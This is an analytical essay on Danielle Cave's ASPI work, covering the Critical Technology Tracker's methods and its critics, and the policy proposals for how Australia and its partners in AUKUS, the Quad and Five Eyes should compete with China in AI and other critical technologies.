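# Danielle Cave on how democracies should compete with China in AI and critical technology

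## Danielle Cave and the evidence that China leads in technology research

Danielle Cave is an Australian security analyst who has written on how democracies should compete with China in critical technologies, which governments treat as vital to security, the economy or society. Examples include AI, quantum computing and advanced batteries. She did most of this work at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that the Australian Government founded in 2001. According to an early biography, the Lowy Institute's *Danielle Cave*, she was a research associate at Lowy, another Australian think tank, before becoming a senior analyst in ASPI's International Cyber Policy Centre and a doctoral student at the Australian National University. She later became ASPI's Director of Executive, Strategy and Research, a title she still held in April 2025, when she appeared on the programme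 of a Canberra conference, UNSW Canberra's *The Athena Series* (2025). She had left by June 2026, and in *Funding & Team* (2026) ASPI thanks her among former staff for "foundational" contributions.

Cave's best-known contribution is to the Critical Technology Tracker, a dataset that ranks countries by their research in each critical technology. ASPI launched it in March 2023 with funding from the US State Department and others. Cave and her co-authors concluded from it that China leads most of these fields and that democracies need to catch up, both individually and together.

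Three partnerships recur in that argument. AUKUS is a security partnership between Australia, the UK and the US. Its first pillar is to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines, and its Pillar 2 covers advanced technologies, including AI. The Quad is the diplomatic grouping of Australia, India, Japan and the US. Its leaders met in Manila in November 2026 for their first summit in two years, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *United by China dread, Quad reloads, joins hands on critical tech* (2026). Five Eyes is the intelligence-sharing partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US.

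### How the Tracker counts

The Tracker uses academic papers as its data. *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (Gaida, Wong-Leung and colleagues, 2023), which lists Cave as fourth author, describes the method for the first 44 technologies. Most of those came from a list the Australian Government drew up in 2022, according to ASPI's *List of Technologies* (2025).

For each technology, the team wrote a search query for Web of Science, a database of academic publications, and refined it to find relevant papers and exclude irrelevant ones. This took care because some terms have more than one meaning. For example, "microsatellite" can mean a small satellite or a repeating stretch of DNA. The 44 queries returned 2.2 million papers from 2018 to 2022, with 871 in the smallest set and 526,738 in the largest.

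The team then kept the most cited 10% of papers in each technology, which count as high-impact research in the Tracker. They selected these papers separately for each year because older papers have had longer to collect citations. Each selected paper carries one unit of credit, split equally among its authors. On a paper with five authors, each gets 20%, and if one of them lists two institutions, each institution gets 10%. The team added up these fractions to calculate every country's and institution's share of the world's high-impact research.

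The team uses the H-index as a cross-check. It is the largest number *h* for which a country has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. If a country's only cited papers have 1,000, 5 and 3 citations, its H-index is 3, so a single heavily cited paper has little effect and uncited papers have none. When the two measures put different countries first, the team describes the race as too close to call. The team also counts how many of the world's top ten institutions in a technology, ranked by high-impact output, are in the leading country.

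The Tracker combines that institution count with the country shares to produce its most quoted label, technology monopoly risk, a rating of how concentrated expertise is in one country. The risk is medium if the leading country has at least five of the top ten institutions and at least twice the runner-up's share of high-impact research. It is high if the country has at least eight of those institutions and at least three times the runner-up's share. Otherwise, it is low.

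| Technology, 2018–2022 | China's share | Runner-up's share | Ratio | Top-10 institutions in China | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI algorithms and hardware accelerators | 36.62% | 13.26% | 2.76 | 7 | Medium |
| Machine learning | 33.20% | 17.93% | 1.85 | 7 | Low |
| Advanced aircraft engines, including hypersonics | 48.49% | 11.69% | 4.15 | 7 | Medium |
| Advanced optical communications | 37.69% | 12.76% | 2.95 | 8 | Medium |
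| Advanced radiofrequency communications, including 5G and 6G | 29.65% | 9.50% | 3.12 | 8 | High |

AI algorithms and hardware accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI software) pass both tests for medium and fail both for high. Machine learning also has seven Chinese institutions in the top ten, but it rates low because China's lead is less than double. In aircraft engines, China publishes more than four times as much as the runner-up and would rate high with one more institution in the top ten. Optical communications misses a high rating because the ratio between China and the runner-up is 0.05 too low. The thresholds are sensible enough as a screen, but a very small change in the underlying figures can change a technology's colour on the Tracker's traffic light.

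A separate part of the Tracker uses the career histories that authors post on ORCID, a register of researchers, to map where they studied and where they now work. From these histories, the team reports that researchers with postgraduate training in a Five Eyes country write about a fifth of China's high-impact papers. The samples can be tiny, though. For aircraft engines, there are only 85 complete career histories worldwide. The published percentages for authors working in China (68.6% trained in China, 21.6% in Five Eyes countries, 2% in Japan) are consistent with a group of 51 people, in which Japan's 2% would be one person.

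### From 37 of 44 technologies to 69 of 74

China led in 37 of the 44 technologies in March 2023 and the US in the other seven. Cave also co-wrote the next big report, *ASPI's two-decade Critical Technology Tracker* (Wong Leung, Robin and Cave, 2024), which took the data back to 2003. ASPI has since published two updates on its commentary site, The Strategist, both with the main title *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025, 2026).

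| Published | Papers from | Technologies that China leads | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 2018–2022 | 37 of 44 | 84% |
| August 2024 | 2019–2023 | 57 of 64 | 89% |
| December 2025 | 2020–2024 | 66 of 74 | 89% |
| March 2026 | 2021–2025 | 69 of 74 | 93% |

The rise from 37 to 69 is partly due to the longer list. A fairer comparison uses the same list throughout. On the 64 technologies in the 2024 report, ASPI had China ahead in 52 for 2018–2022 and in 57 a year later. China led eight of the ten technologies that ASPI added in December 2025, which leaves 58 of the older 64, a gain of one. Consecutive editions also share four of their five years of papers, so they rely mostly on the same evidence.

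The long-term data is harder to dismiss, because it shows a reversal too large to be a quirk of how the list of technologies was compiled. In 2003–2007 the US led in 60 of the 64 technologies and China in three. Cave and her co-authors wrote that the two countries had since "effectively switched places", a line the Australian Computer Society repeated in its coverage.

The leads have also deepened. The first report rated the monopoly risk as high for eight of 44 technologies. By March 2026, The Strategist put the figure at 41 of 74, up from 33 one edition earlier. Machine learning had gone from low risk in 2023 to high, and the lead in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text and speech, had passed from the US to China.

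### From papers to power

Publishing a large share of research papers doesn't by itself make a country powerful, and the case for connecting the two rests largely on patents. Cave and her co-authors cite earlier research which found that patents refer to 80% of papers in the top 0.01% by citations, 60% of those in the top 0.1% and 40% of those in the top 1%, but almost never to papers in the bottom half. Patents that draw directly on research are also worth 26% more than comparable ones that don't.

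This is good evidence of a link, but only for a much smaller group of papers than the Tracker counts. The rate has already halved when the group is widened to the top 1%, and the Tracker counts the top 10%. The team considered a top 1% cut-off but found that it left too little data in some technologies. The smallest set, with 871 papers, would have shrunk to about nine.

Cave and her coauthors acknowledge other weaknesses in their evidence. Manufacturing lags behind research, and they give jet engines as an example. China has by far the largest share of high-impact research on advanced engines, but reports persist of reliability problems in the engines it builds. It has also depended on American and Swedish firms for the precision steel in engine bearings. One reviewer asked the team whether somebody who folds good origami but can't yet make decent paper is really good at origami. The team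 thinks China's research effort in this field is probably an attempt to fix those problems. If so, a large research lead can be a sign of weak manufacturing, and nobody can tell from paper counts alone whether a lead reflects strength or weakness.

The Tracker also misses classified research and unpublished company research. Papers in English make up 98.7% of the data, which probably understates China's research a little. The team has withheld its search terms so that nobody can game later editions. That's a reasonable fear, but outsiders can't check whether a query included the wrong papers, and the team uses hundreds of these terms to define a category such as "advanced data analytics".

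Citations themselves are the subject of the sharpest outside objection. Researchers everywhere cite their compatriots more than they would by chance. The 2023 report acknowledges this habit and notes that it favours countries with a large output. Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, measured how much. The three economists took 3.75 million articles that appeared in 461 leading journals between 2000 and 2021, traced 202 million citations to them, and compared two numbers for each country:

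home bias = share of its citations that come from home − its share of the world's publications

The second term is the benchmark, the share of citations a country would supply if nationality made no difference. A country that writes 15% of the world's papers would supply about 15% of the citations to anyone's work, including its own. Chinese papers get 57.2% of their citations from China, so subtracting the benchmark gives a home bias of 42.3 percentage points. The US home bias is 15.9 points. When the economists scaled each country's home citations down to the benchmark, China fell from second place to fourth, behind the US, the UK and Germany.

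Their ranking can't directly replace ASPI's because it adds up all citations since 2000, and China was a minor producer for most of that period, whereas the Tracker looks at recent papers in chosen technologies. Applying the two countries' discounts to the Tracker's 2018–2022 ratios gives a rough idea of how much home bias could matter, though a discount on citations doesn't carry over neatly to membership of the top tenth. China's lead over the US in protective cybersecurity, 1.33 to 1, would disappear. Its lead in machine learning would fall from 1.85 to about 1.3, and in AI algorithms and hardware accelerators from 2.76 to about 1.9. In electric batteries it would fall from 5.5 to about 3.8, though Qiu and colleagues find that China's home bias is largest in chemistry, geoscience and materials science, so batteries may deserve a heavier discount. On these figures, home bias could eliminate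 the narrow leads and many of the monopoly ratings, but the widest leads would remain.

The correction may also go too far. In *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese Scientific Giants?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay compared chemistry papers of similar quality and found that American researchers cite the Chinese ones 28% less than those from other countries. If foreign researchers neglect Chinese work, the share of its citations that come from China rises even without favouritism there. But the same economists report in *Paper tiger?* that in strongly home-biased countries, home citations are less likely to concern the same topic as the paper they cite, which looks more like courtesy than use. Foreign neglect and favouritism at home probably both raise China's home share.

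A different objection would apply even if the Tracker measured invention perfectly. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) that invention is the wrong thing to watch, because countries grow rich by diffusion, the spread of a technology through ordinary firms and industries. The Soviet Union is the warning example. By 1970 it spent a larger share of national output on research than any other country and produced about twice as many science PhDs as the US. Yet a 1969 CIA assessment found no major branch of industry where the average Soviet technology in use matched that of the US or Western Europe, and a productivity slowdown followed.

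Ding sees the same gap in China. The country ranked 83rd in the world on an index of access to and use of information technology, 67 places below the US. For AI, Ding counted the universities able to train ordinary AI engineers, defined as those with at least one researcher who had published at least one paper at a leading AI conference. China had 29 in 2020–2021 and the US had 159. Those numbers are now five years old and the field has changed a lot since, so they are weaker evidence than the historical argument.

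How far this objection applies to Cave's argument depends on what she and her co-authors fear. Ding (2023), in testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, limited the argument to long-run economic growth and said that it had "less bearing" on other ways in which technology affects national security. For example, a military can benefit from a few hundred hypersonic missiles whether or not provincial factories have adopted digital technology. But the objection counts heavily against the 2023 report's broader claim that China has built the foundations to become the world's leading science and technology superpower.

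Cave and her co-authors anticipated this objection in 2023. They offered the data as insight into "strategy, intent and potential future capabilities", not as a measure of present strength, and they said outright that it wouldn't show rates of diffusion. Their main example is the nuclear-capable hypersonic glide vehicle that China tested in 2021, reportedly to the surprise of US intelligence. China accounted for 48% of high-impact research on advanced engines, 58% on coatings and 46% on novel metamaterials (engineered materials with properties not found in nature), all relevant to flight above five times the speed of sound. They argue that anyone watching those numbers would have been less surprised by the test.

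This is persuasive evidence of intent. Large leads in several fields that one weapon needs are unlikely to be an accident in a country whose leaders keep announcing such aims. It is weaker evidence that the Tracker predicts capability, because the case was chosen after the event and the papers run to 2022, a year past the test. The same Tracker entry also covers the jet engines with the reliability problems, so one research lead has accompanied both a striking success and a continuing difficulty. A proper trial would use only data up to some earlier date, set a waiting period, and count failed predictions as well as successful ones.

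### Where China and the US stand in AI

AI provides a rough version of that trial. In December 2025, ASPI rated generative AI, which produces text and images, as having a high risk of a Chinese monopoly. A year later, the strongest publicly available models come from the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese and some months behind the American ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, ranks first among open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

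So China is in second place in AI, the technology that gets the most attention, despite its dominant share of the research. Part of the explanation must be the blind spot that the authors admitted to, since much of what makes a leading model good stays inside the company that trained it. Another part is hardware, which can't be measured by counting papers. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American firm Nvidia. Washington has worked to keep it that way. The Interpreter's *US-China*, from the Lowy Institute, describes export controls as one of the main tools for protecting the American lead.

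ASPI's figures on where researchers work also fit the American lead better than its paper counts do. In the December 2025 update, The Strategist reported that the US employs the largest share of the researchers behind both the top 1% and the top 10% of papers across all 74 technologies.

A defender of the Tracker could reply that research output is a sign of future strength. The US dominated the research rankings in the early 2000s, and its present strength in AI may be a delayed result, in which case China would see similar benefits from its research in the 2030s. Chinese labs have also stayed within months of the frontier with much less computing power, which would be hard to do without many skilled researchers.

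## What each democracy should do at home: money, talent and sovereign capability

Governments can influence how many skilled researchers they train and whether those researchers find funding and jobs at home. In 2023 Gaida and colleagues, including Cave, made 23 recommendations, 14 of which concern what a government can do by itself with taxes, grants, universities and visas. Most of these involve spending money or attracting people. Two would restrict what researchers can do, and they have drawn the strongest criticism.

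### Money for research and new firms

Cave and her co-authors worry that promising researchers leave for countries with more venture capital, which is investment in young firms that could fail or grow very fast. Their example is PsiQuantum, a quantum computing start-up that went to Silicon Valley in 2015 because Australia lacked a suitable technology industry. They want governments to change tax rules so that more private money goes to venture capital firms that back new technology.

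They also suggest that governments match private investment. At their example rate of 40%, a government would add $4 million to a private investment of $10 million. They recommend this for resource-rich countries such as Australia, Canada and Norway, where a mining boom can offer such high returns that other industries go short of investment. Matching lets people who are risking their own money choose the projects. But the government may help fund deals that investors would have made anyway, and the recommendation has no safeguard against that.

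Universities often lack the resources to turn research into products. The authors therefore want governments and businesses to build commercialisation hubs, ideally beside a centre of excellence in the same technology. Their models include the ties between Silicon Valley and the University of California, and DARPA, the US military's agency for high-risk research. Such hubs partly answer Jeffrey Ding's objection that the spread of a technology matters more than its invention. But they mostly help new technology firms, while Ding is concerned with whether ordinary firms adopt existing technology.

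The authors want a clear national strategy for each important technology and cite Taiwan as an example. They say its government persuaded American chip companies to train Taiwanese researchers in the 1990s and hired Morris Chang from Intel to set up TSMC, now the world's largest contract chipmaker. They get the dates and Chang's background wrong, since TSMC was founded in 1987 and Chang had spent most of his career at Texas Instruments. Taiwan's government did send engineers to the US for training and did recruit Chang, so the example still supports the idea. But it is only one success, and a fair test would also include national strategies that failed.

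The largest proposal is a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) for critical technology. Its returns would pay for venture capital and help young firms expand, and industry would invest alongside it. The authors would reserve a minimum share, which they don't specify, for high-risk, high-reward projects chosen by a government body with access to both open and classified research. They suggest a fund of 0.5% to 0.7% of gross national income, or $5 billion to $7 billion for a $1 trillion economy.

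The text describes funds that governments "add to each year" but doesn't say whether the percentage is the fund's total size or the yearly payment. If $5 billion to $7 billion is the total, a 5% return would provide $250 million to $350 million a year. If it is the yearly payment, the fund would hold $50 billion to $70 billion after a decade, before returns. According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Environmental research leading government R&D spending* (2026), Australian government spending on research and development (R&D) was 0.16% of GDP in 2024–25. A yearly payment would be three to four times that share.

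The authors propose tying these measures together with a Technology Act similar to the US CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor manufacturing and research. They also want governments to fund technology programmes at think tanks, which could benefit ASPI itself.

### Why research takes decades to build

The authors warn that research excellence "isn't a tap". A team takes a long time to become the best in the world at something, and a government can destroy decades of investment by cutting the team's funding under short-term pressure. When a laboratory closes, its researchers take other jobs or move abroad, and many won't return even if funding is restored.

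The Tracker's history supports the first half of this argument, since China took about two decades to overtake the US in most technologies. The evidence for the second half is weaker, because a country can fall in a ranking when a rival grows faster, even if its own research capacity hasn't shrunk. A stronger test may be coming, as a later update of the Tracker cites a projection that China will overtake the US in public R&D spending by 2028, and ASPI expects American funding cuts to bring that date forward.

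Publishing more papers wouldn't be enough, either. Russia ranks well in many technologies by number of papers but drops out of the top 20 when the Tracker counts only the most cited ones. So the authors warn governments against rewarding volume, and they focus on people instead.

They want PhD stipends to at least equal the minimum wage. Australia's base stipend, A$28,854 a year in their example, made a PhD impossible for many people and encouraged others to drop out when they needed a living wage. They would raise stipends in every field because higher enrolment would also help universities pay for buildings, equipment and services.

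Other measures are for critical technologies only. Governments would fund more specialised scholarships, perhaps favouring their own citizens, and pay technology companies to run large trainee programmes. They would also give research degrees in these fields extra weight when calculating university funding, to encourage universities to expand them. The authors suggest subsidised courses, rebates and mentoring for people already at work. They acknowledge that job opportunities after a PhD are also inadequate. A country that raises stipends without creating jobs will partly be training researchers for other countries.

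### Visa screening and limits on experts

Cave and her co-authors also recommend continuous visa screening to limit the loss of sensitive knowledge. Screening would be strictest for visitors from the defence research organisations of non-partner governments and for people in foreign technology-transfer programmes. Officials would work with universities and keep the precautions proportionate to each research programme's security risk.

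More controversially, they ask governments to consider export controls on talent. A government could, for example, stop its top experts from leading a cyber, nuclear or defence technology programme in Russia, China or Iran. The controls should apply only where the government has clearly identified a serious national security risk, and should restrict freedom of movement as little as possible. Governments should publish lists of the countries and research areas covered. The authors cite US restrictions on Americans working for Chinese semiconductor companies as a recent example.

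Laurenceson and Sun (2026), who lead the Australia-China Relations Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), make the most detailed case against such curbs. Like Cave, they start from China's strength in research, but they draw the opposite conclusion. Since 2020, researchers at Chinese institutions have appeared on 55% of the world's top-tier science and engineering papers (the most cited 10%), compared with 5% for Australia. Papers written jointly by researchers in the two countries make up 52% of Australia's top-tier output but only 4% of China's. Ending this collaboration would therefore do little to slow China and could badly damage Australian research.

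These figures probably overstate the damage a well-targeted policy would do, because they cover all of science and engineering, while the 2023 recommendations concern only sensitive work. They also seem to count a paper in full for every country with an author on it, whereas the Tracker divides the credit. They rely on citations, so the home bias that Qiu and colleagues found affects them too. But the imbalance is so large that it would remain even after a big correction.

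The curbs already seem to reach well beyond a few sensitive projects. In *Weaving a cocoon to imprison itself*, Laurenceson and Sun (2026) report that the share of Australian Research Council science and engineering grants involving China has halved since 2019. The education minister, Jason Clare, can override the council's expert reviewers on security grounds, and he stopped 13 grants in May 2026. Laurenceson and Sun (2026) write in FT Chinese that collaboration has practically stopped in some areas, such as quantum computing and AI.

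Australian law doesn't require universities to go this far. The government tightened its export controls in 2024 to align them with those of its AUKUS partners, but exempted fundamental research, meaning work intended for publication. Even research on composites for lightweight armour could qualify for the exemption, according to Defence Department training material. Laurenceson and Sun argue that many universities give up Chinese partners anyway because the guidelines are unclear and the paperwork is heavy.

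The size of the loss is harder to establish. Laurenceson and Sun rely partly on interviews with Chinese-Australian scientists, who are among those most affected by the rules. One expert in metallic materials told them that work that takes five years in Australia might take one in China. They have also heard that several elite researchers have left, but they give no count. Few scientists will discuss the matter openly. UTS (2026) reported that the organisers of a June webinar couldn't recruit a single Chinese-background researcher in science or engineering for the panel.

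There are risks on the other side too. Laurenceson and Sun accept that Australia's domestic intelligence agency, ASIO, disrupted a Chinese plot to infiltrate a research institution. ASIO disclosed the plot in 2023. They say that defence-related objectives account for only 1.8% of university R&D spending, but civilian research can also have military uses. Publication doesn't make research harmless either. Cave and her co-authors based their warning about hypersonic missiles on published papers.

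It can be hard to decide whether to work with a Chinese university. The Harbin Institute of Technology, for example, belongs to the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of Chinese universities with military links. It is also one of two institutions to rank in the top 20 in 11 of the 2023 Tracker's 12 advanced materials fields. Refusing to work with Harbin would reduce a security risk, but it would cut Australians off from some of the strongest researchers in those fields.

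Cave and her co-authors argue for proportionate rules, and on paper this meets much of the criticism. They didn't ask universities to abandon China. But governments find it hard to keep such rules narrow. In August 2026, the Australian Government cancelled a joint college between the Australian National University (ANU) and Shandong University on national security grounds. Brian Schmidt, a Nobel laureate in physics and former head of ANU, said that the college had no research capability and posed "almost no risk", according to UTS's *If the US can't afford to keep China out, can Australia?* (2026). The college's students spent three years as undergraduates in China before transferring to Canberra. Unless the government had information that Schmidt lacked, the decision fails Cave and her co-authors' test of proportionality.

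The US is going further. In July 2026 the National Science Foundation moved to stop its grants from supporting work with institutions on US restricted lists. Sun (2026) says this would rule out nearly all Chinese research institutions. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank, argues that such limits may hurt the US more than China because American research depends heavily on attracting foreign talent. Narrow controls are still defensible, but governments should publish how many grants they stop and visas they refuse in each field, so that outsiders can check whether the controls stay narrow.

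### Sovereign AI without going it alone

Sovereign capability is a country's ability to develop or run a technology without depending on a foreign supplier that could cut it off. This is hard to achieve in AI because a middle-sized country such as Australia can't match American or Chinese spending.

ASPI published *DeepSeek's disruption* in The Strategist in 2025, after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released R1, an AI model that performed well at a reportedly low cost. The article argued that sovereignty meant contributing to joint efforts rather than leaving allies to do all the hard work. It called reliance on China a security threat, but added that "overreliance on the US is national negligence". It wanted Australia to invest first in AI for defence, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and to work with allies through AUKUS and other groups.

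A second ASPI article, *Australia needs Australian AI* (The Strategist, 2025), drew a more hopeful lesson from DeepSeek, which reportedly had about 300 staff and spent less than US$6 million on its model, compared with $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. ASPI concluded that talent mattered more than a giant budget and recommended support for education, research and open-source developers. The comparison probably makes competing look too easy. As the article acknowledges, the US$6 million may not be the full cost, and DeepSeek may have acquired advanced chips before American export controls took effect.

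Running a model is much more realistic for Australia than building a leading one. A country with its own data centres can download an open-weight model, keep its citizens' data at home, and continue using the model even if the developer withdraws it. But the best open-weight models are Chinese, and ASPI objected to DeepSeek's political censorship as well as its data storage. The model refused to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, and hosting a model in Sydney doesn't by itself change what it learned in training. Australia would need people who can test and retrain these models, as well as the computers to run them. Running its own models would reduce Australia's dependence on other countries but not end it, because it would still have to buy the chips abroad.

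The critics at UTS agree with much of this. In *DeepSeek's success challenges assumptions about Chinese tech companies*, Sun and Zhang also call for Australian AI infrastructure and a domestic talent pool, but they would choose partners mainly for the quality of their research. Either approach needs many more skilled people. The Perth USAsia Centre's *AI in Australia's interests* cites an industry estimate that Australia had about 33,600 AI workers in 2023, a sixth of the number it may need by 2030.

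### What Australia has done since 2023

Australia has adopted or considered several similar policies. *Ambitious Australia* (2026), written by an independent expert panel for the government-commissioned Strategic Examination of R&D, made 20 recommendations, including wider venture capital incentives and higher stipends in priority fields. Tax breaks for investors and higher stipends are common ideas, so the overlap doesn't show that Cave influenced the government. The panel also found more than 150 federal programmes and wanted to simplify and concentrate them before adding much new funding, whereas Cave and her co-authors proposed a large new fund.

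The government began to respond in its May 2026 Budget. Industry minister Tim Ayres announced wider tax incentives for venture capital from July 2027 and tax refunds for loss-making start-ups from July 2028. The government also raised tax support for core R&D and expects young firms to do $400 million more R&D a year as a result, according to the law firm Mallesons.

The Australian Academy of Science's *A starting point, not a solution* welcomed a new national council to coordinate research, but found that the government was paying for new science spending by cutting existing programmes. The government redirected about A$800 million from one commercialisation programme and closed another worth about A$86 million, the opposite of what Cave and her co-authors recommended. Australia spends 1.69% of GDP on R&D, below the OECD average of 2.72%. Government R&D spending also fell by 4% after inflation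 between 2022–23 and 2024–25, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics.

PhD students are somewhat better off. The base stipend rose from A$28,854 in 2022 to A$34,315 in 2026 and will reach A$35,550 in 2027, according to the Department of Education's *Historical stipend rates for postgraduate research students*. That is still far below the full-time minimum wage, about A$49,300 a year from July 2025, though full-time students don't pay tax on the stipend. CAPA, the national body for postgraduate students, says that the review panel proposed A$50,000 for priority fields and that the current minimum stipend barely meets the poverty line.

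ASPI was still calling for a coordinated national AI strategy in April 2025, in The Strategist's *As China's AI industry grows, Australia must support its own*. The government has since adopted a National AI Plan. The 2026 Budget provides up to A$70 million in grants to develop and commercialise AI, and continues work on an AI Safety Institute. The review panel also wanted state-of-the-art computing for researchers, including AI chips. The Australian Academy of Science says that the national supercomputers are oversubscribed and nearing the end of their lives, and that the Budget has no money to replace them.

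## What democracies should do together through AUKUS, the Quad and other partnerships

Even with more money and researchers, a country of Australia's size can't keep up in every critical technology. Cave argued for sharing the work before the Tracker existed. When Australia, the UK and the US announced AUKUS in September 2021, most commentary dealt with the submarines and France's anger at the deal. Within days, Hanson and Cave (2021) argued in *Beyond Submarines* that this commentary missed the bigger opportunity. Fergus Hanson was then director of ASPI's International Cyber Policy Centre, and Cave was its deputy director.

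Hanson and Cave expected future conflicts to involve not only military force but also cyberattacks, disinformation, economic coercion and disrupted supply chains, and submarines can do little about these other threats. They thought AUKUS would matter most as a way to share technology, especially in AI and quantum, and to link the three countries' research, industries and supply chains. They gave no figures comparing the partners with China and proposed no specific joint programmes, but Cave and her co-authors supplied both in 2023.

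### Adding up research shares

The 2023 recommendations for joint work rely on the idea of an aggregate lead, which a group of countries holds when its combined share of high-impact research is larger than China's. The Tracker splits the credit for each paper, so adding up national shares doesn't count a jointly written paper twice.

ASPI applied the idea to AUKUS in June 2023 in *AUKUS Relevant Technologies*, which ranks countries in 23 technologies that ASPI considered important to Pillar 2. China led in 19 and the US in four. When the three partners' shares were combined, AUKUS led in eight: the four where the US was already ahead and the first four in this table.

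| Technology, 2018–2022 | China | US | AUKUS combined | AUKUS lead or deficit (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protective cybersecurity | 22.3% | 16.8% | 27.8% | +5.5 |
| Advanced robotics | 27.9% | 24.6% | 33.0% | +5.1 |
| Autonomous systems operation | 26.2% | 21.0% | 29.6% | +3.4 |
| Adversarial AI | 30.9% | 25.1% | 33.7% | +2.8 |
| Machine learning | 33.2% | 17.9% | 24.5% | −8.7 |
| Autonomous underwater vehicles | 56.9% | 9.5% | 14.3% | −42.6 |
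| Hypersonic detection and tracking | 73.3% | 14.1% | 18.7% | −54.6 |

In adversarial AI, which includes ways to reverse-engineer AI systems, the US share alone is 5.8 points below China's. The UK and Australia together add 8.6 points, which puts AUKUS narrowly ahead. In advanced robotics, the US trails by 3.3 points, but the UK and Australia add 8.4, which also puts AUKUS ahead.

China had 73.3% of the research in hypersonic detection, so no coalition of other countries could overtake it. ASPI noted that China's lead was too large for any grouping to match in "a number of" areas. Strictly, that is true only where China had more than half of the research, as it did in three of the 23 technologies: hypersonic detection, underwater vehicles and coatings.

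Elsewhere a coalition could in theory get ahead of China, but it might have to be large. In machine learning, the US and the next four countries had a combined 32.8%, just short of China's share, so it would take at least six countries to get ahead. The Strategist's *AUKUS* (2023), published with the ranking, suggested also working with Canada, Japan and India. India was in the top ten for every technology on the list.

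The home bias that Qiu and colleagues measured may make AUKUS look weaker here than it is. But an aggregate lead only adds up the partners' shares of research. The US, the UK and Australia would have the same combined 33.7% of high-impact research on adversarial AI even if their researchers didn't work together, and Chinese researchers can read the published papers too. The combined share becomes an advantage only if the partners can do something together that they couldn't do separately. Gaida and colleagues likewise say that the partners will need far deeper collaboration to realise such leads fully.

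### Visas, friend-shoring and shared grants

Their plan for that collaboration starts with reciprocal technology visas between members of groupings such as AUKUS and the Quad. These would let both new and established researchers move easily and work in any member country. A research student's enrolment in one country would count in another, and the student could stay and work for a guaranteed period after finishing. Visa holders would also get a preferential route to permanent residency or citizenship.

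Members would then friend-shore research, which means moving research or supply chains to trusted partner countries. Each country would concentrate on its strengths and get guaranteed supplies in areas where it was vulnerable. The authors suggest that some groups could go further and sign a formal agreement that puts each country in charge of a set of related technologies. Each would build the research and commercialisation hubs for its technologies and host researchers from the others.

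Some research grants, modelled on part of the EU's Horizon Europe programme, would go only to countries that had joined the visa and friend-shoring arrangements. Each project would need researchers from several of these countries and would have to train young researchers, for example through "sandwich" PhDs, in which a student spends part of the degree abroad. A country could join the friend-shoring arrangements only if it also signed up to the visas and funded scholarships for PhD exchanges.

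The conditions stop a government from taking the grants while keeping out its partners' researchers. They also make the whole plan depend on immigration policy, since a government that couldn't get its parliament to approve the visas would lose access to everything else. Reciprocal visas wouldn't necessarily produce equal flows of researchers. The authors hope the route to residency will help reverse the brain drain, but it would also make it easier for an Australian quantum physicist to settle permanently in California.

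Dividing technologies among partners is also in some tension with sovereign capability. If Japan takes charge of one technology and Australia of another, each has to trust the other to keep supplying its technology. Depending on each other is safer than depending on China, but the authors don't explain what would make a supply guarantee hold in a crisis, when the supplying country might need the goods itself.

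The Tracker report suggests five groups of countries that could share grants, but on its own figures none of them would turn a Chinese lead into a joint one. It proposes the Quad and Singapore for nanoscale materials, and the Quad, South Korea, Germany and Singapore for hydrogen and ammonia power. China had 58% and 60% of high-impact research in those fields, so neither group could take a combined lead. For high-specification machining, the report proposes India, the US and the UK, but even the three countries ranked directly behind China had only 29% between them, against China's 36%. The other two suggestions are for space launch systems and small satellites, where the US was already ahead. The grants could still be worthwhile if they narrowed a gap or gave the partners a second source of supply, but governments would need to judge them by those aims instead of by whether they produced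 a lead.

### A joint centre on Chinese technology

The other large proposal is for a China technology centre that the Five Eyes countries and Japan would run together. It would collect and analyse information on selected technologies and report to decision-makers in all six countries. It would have new teams and structures instead of a patchwork of existing ones. Members would second staff to the centre and could take turns leading it. India and South Korea might join later.

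The centre would begin with open sources, such as research papers and company records, and add classified work once the members had learned to cooperate. This is probably the most practical feature of the plan, because governments could start quickly and find out whether they work well together before any of them had to share secrets. The Tracker shows how much a small team can learn from published papers. But a centre that never moved beyond open sources would miss secret research, as the Tracker does.

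Several related recommendations concern intelligence. Each country's agencies should have a common strategy for critical technologies, both to help their governments catch up and to find out how advanced China really is. They should share technical and data skills, as well as information, with partner agencies. They should also work more with businesses and research institutes, and fund more open-source research outside government. The last recommendation is that intelligence chiefs speak in public more often, because citizens have a right to frank advice about technological threats.

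### Pillar 2 from trials to undersea drones

In April 2023, before ASPI published its AUKUS ranking, the three countries tested jointly developed AI on drones at Upavon airfield in England as part of Pillar 2. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2023), the partners swapped AI models between their aircraft and retrained models during flight, which it called world firsts. If swapping works reliably, an Australian drone could use a British model without waiting for Australia to build its own. Janes, a defence publisher, reported later trials that built on this one, but the UK's defence laboratory was still saying that the technology would go onto national platforms "once proven".

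Governments have made more measurable progress on export controls. Under American rules, a company usually needs a licence to send defence technology abroad, even to a close ally. Since September 2024, approved organisations in the three AUKUS countries can trade much of this technology with each other without a licence. More than 700 Australian and British organisations had joined the scheme by the end of 2025, according to the US Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025).

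The exemption doesn't cover every technology, though. The department checked three months of licence requests for Australia and the UK and found that about 18% involved technologies on its excluded list. It processed those requests in 16.6 days on average, so the delay is now fairly short. But each country keeps its own excluded list, and the department says the three will never match perfectly. It also rejected a complaint that an exclusion in the submersible-vessels category would disrupt both pillars of AUKUS.

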